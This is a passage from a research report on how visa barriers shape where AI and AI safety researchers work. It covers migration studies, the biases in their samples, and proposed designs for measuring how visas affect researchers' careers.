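Of the 675 NeurIPS authors, exactly 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working in the United States in 2019. Six years later, Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of them were still at US institutions, ten had gone to China and three were in other countries.

The Hoover Institution seems to have found the reverse when it traced the careers of researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Of those who had worked in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. In the latest update, a year after the first count, 145 of 271 researchers had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States, most had gone back to China.

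The two results differ mainly because the studies counted different people. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and checked who had left. Hoover started with people who had worked on DeepSeek's models, so it was bound to find many who had returned to China and miss those who had stayed in the United States. Its figures show that DeepSeek can do leading work with researchers trained mostly in China, but they cannot show how likely a Chinese researcher in the United States is to go home.

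Neither study recorded anyone's visa. Some of the 87 may have had green cards or US citizenship, which would have protected them from most of the rules described in earlier sections.

The number of new arrivals may have changed more. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors at US institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang think a growing number of talented Chinese researchers are choosing not to come to the US. They describe long visa delays, talk of banning Chinese students, and much better opportunities in China. The conference data cannot separate the effect of the US deterrents from that of the opportunities in China.

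### What is known about AI safety

We found no AI safety training programme that publishes where its graduates now live, broken down by whether they needed a visa. We also found no survey of people in the field that asked about visas.

Existing figures do not measure how visas affect where researchers work. Anthropic's job offers to its fellows went to people who already had the right to work, and the share of MATS fellows who continue into an extension does not show where they worked a year later.

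A single job placement rate for all graduates could also mislead. If a programme reported that 70% of its graduates had jobs in a hub, the rate could be 90% for those who needed no visa and 50% for an equally large group who needed one. Programmes already ask applicants about work authorization, so they could easily report the two groups separately.

The nearest substitute is *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, the older survey of machine learning researchers. According to Aiken and colleagues' summary, most of those outside the United States were considering moving there, and Britain and Canada were also popular. Safety researchers may well have similar preferences, but the survey covers people who already publish at leading conferences, not newcomers like Meera.

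### People who never applied

All of these data leave out many people who gave up before they could be counted. Glennon can count a lost hire only if the employer started the paperwork, not if a manager chose an American because the lottery was too uncertain. The CSET survey covers only people who got into the United States and finished a doctorate there. Fellowships have data on their applicants, but not on people who read "no visa sponsorship" and didn't apply.

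The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this could matter. There are two groups of 100 equally capable graduates, and a fellowship accepts one applicant in ten from each.

| | No visa needed | Visa needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capable graduates | 100 | 100 |
| Apply | 60 | 20 |
| Accepted | 6 | 2 |
| Able to attend | 6 | 1 |

Of the eight people the fellowship accepted, its records show that it lost one to a visa refusal. But the gap between the groups is five people, four of whom never applied. Helping everyone it accepted to get a visa would therefore recover only one of the five.

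Visas don't explain every missing applicant. Some people don't apply because they want to stay near their parents, have a better offer at home or have never heard of the fellowship. Those reasons may be more common among people who live far from a hub, who are also more likely to need a visa. A study therefore has to find out whether the missing people would have applied under different rules, not just count them.

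The data can also understate the barriers because of who remains in them. Someone who has got through a student visa, OPT and two lotteries probably has an unusually strong record, a patient employer or enough savings to wait.

### A study that could settle the question

A better study would start before participants need visas. SPAR would be a good place to recruit because it is online and open to people who cannot travel. Researchers could record each participant's citizenships, rights to work, family situation and preferred city, along with a mentor's rating of their work. Once a year for three years, they would then ask everyone, including those who had left the field, about applications, offers, visa decisions and where they live.

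People who need visas also differ from people who don't in money, education and distance from home, so comparing the two groups gives only a rough idea of how visas affect where people work. Sudden rule changes allow a fairer comparison. From January 2026, for example, the US entry ban closed the visitor, student and exchange routes to Nigerians but not to Ghanaians. If similar shares of both groups moved to the United States before the ban, a gap that opened afterwards would probably be due to it. Such a study would need records from earlier cohorts and would have to pool several pairs of countries to include enough people.

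Comparing winners and losers of the H-1B lottery would give clearer evidence about people with job offers. The comparison would have to be made within each wage level, since higher-paid candidates now get more entries. If 55% of winners and 40% of losers were working in a hub three years later, a study would need about 170 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 20 small safety employers each entered three people a year, reaching that sample size would take almost six years. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could shorten that time considerably by sharing anonymous results.

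Neither comparison would include people who never applied, but an experiment with advertisements could. A fellowship that sponsors visas could email its mailing list about the next cohort and mention sponsorship in the first line for a random half of the recipients. The other half would see the offer only on the application page. Extra applications from people in the first half who need visas would show how many had not been applying because they assumed they could not come.

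To weigh visas against money and location, the researchers could also ask participants to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs that differ in city, salary, employer and the chance of getting a visa. People do not always act as they say they would, so the researchers would need to compare the answers with the jobs participants later took. If most participants chose San Francisco even when every city offered the same pay and a guaranteed visa, the appeal of its laboratories would be the better explanation for why researchers cluster there. If many chose to stay in Bangalore or Lagos, it would be wrong to assume that visa barriers had kept all of them from moving.
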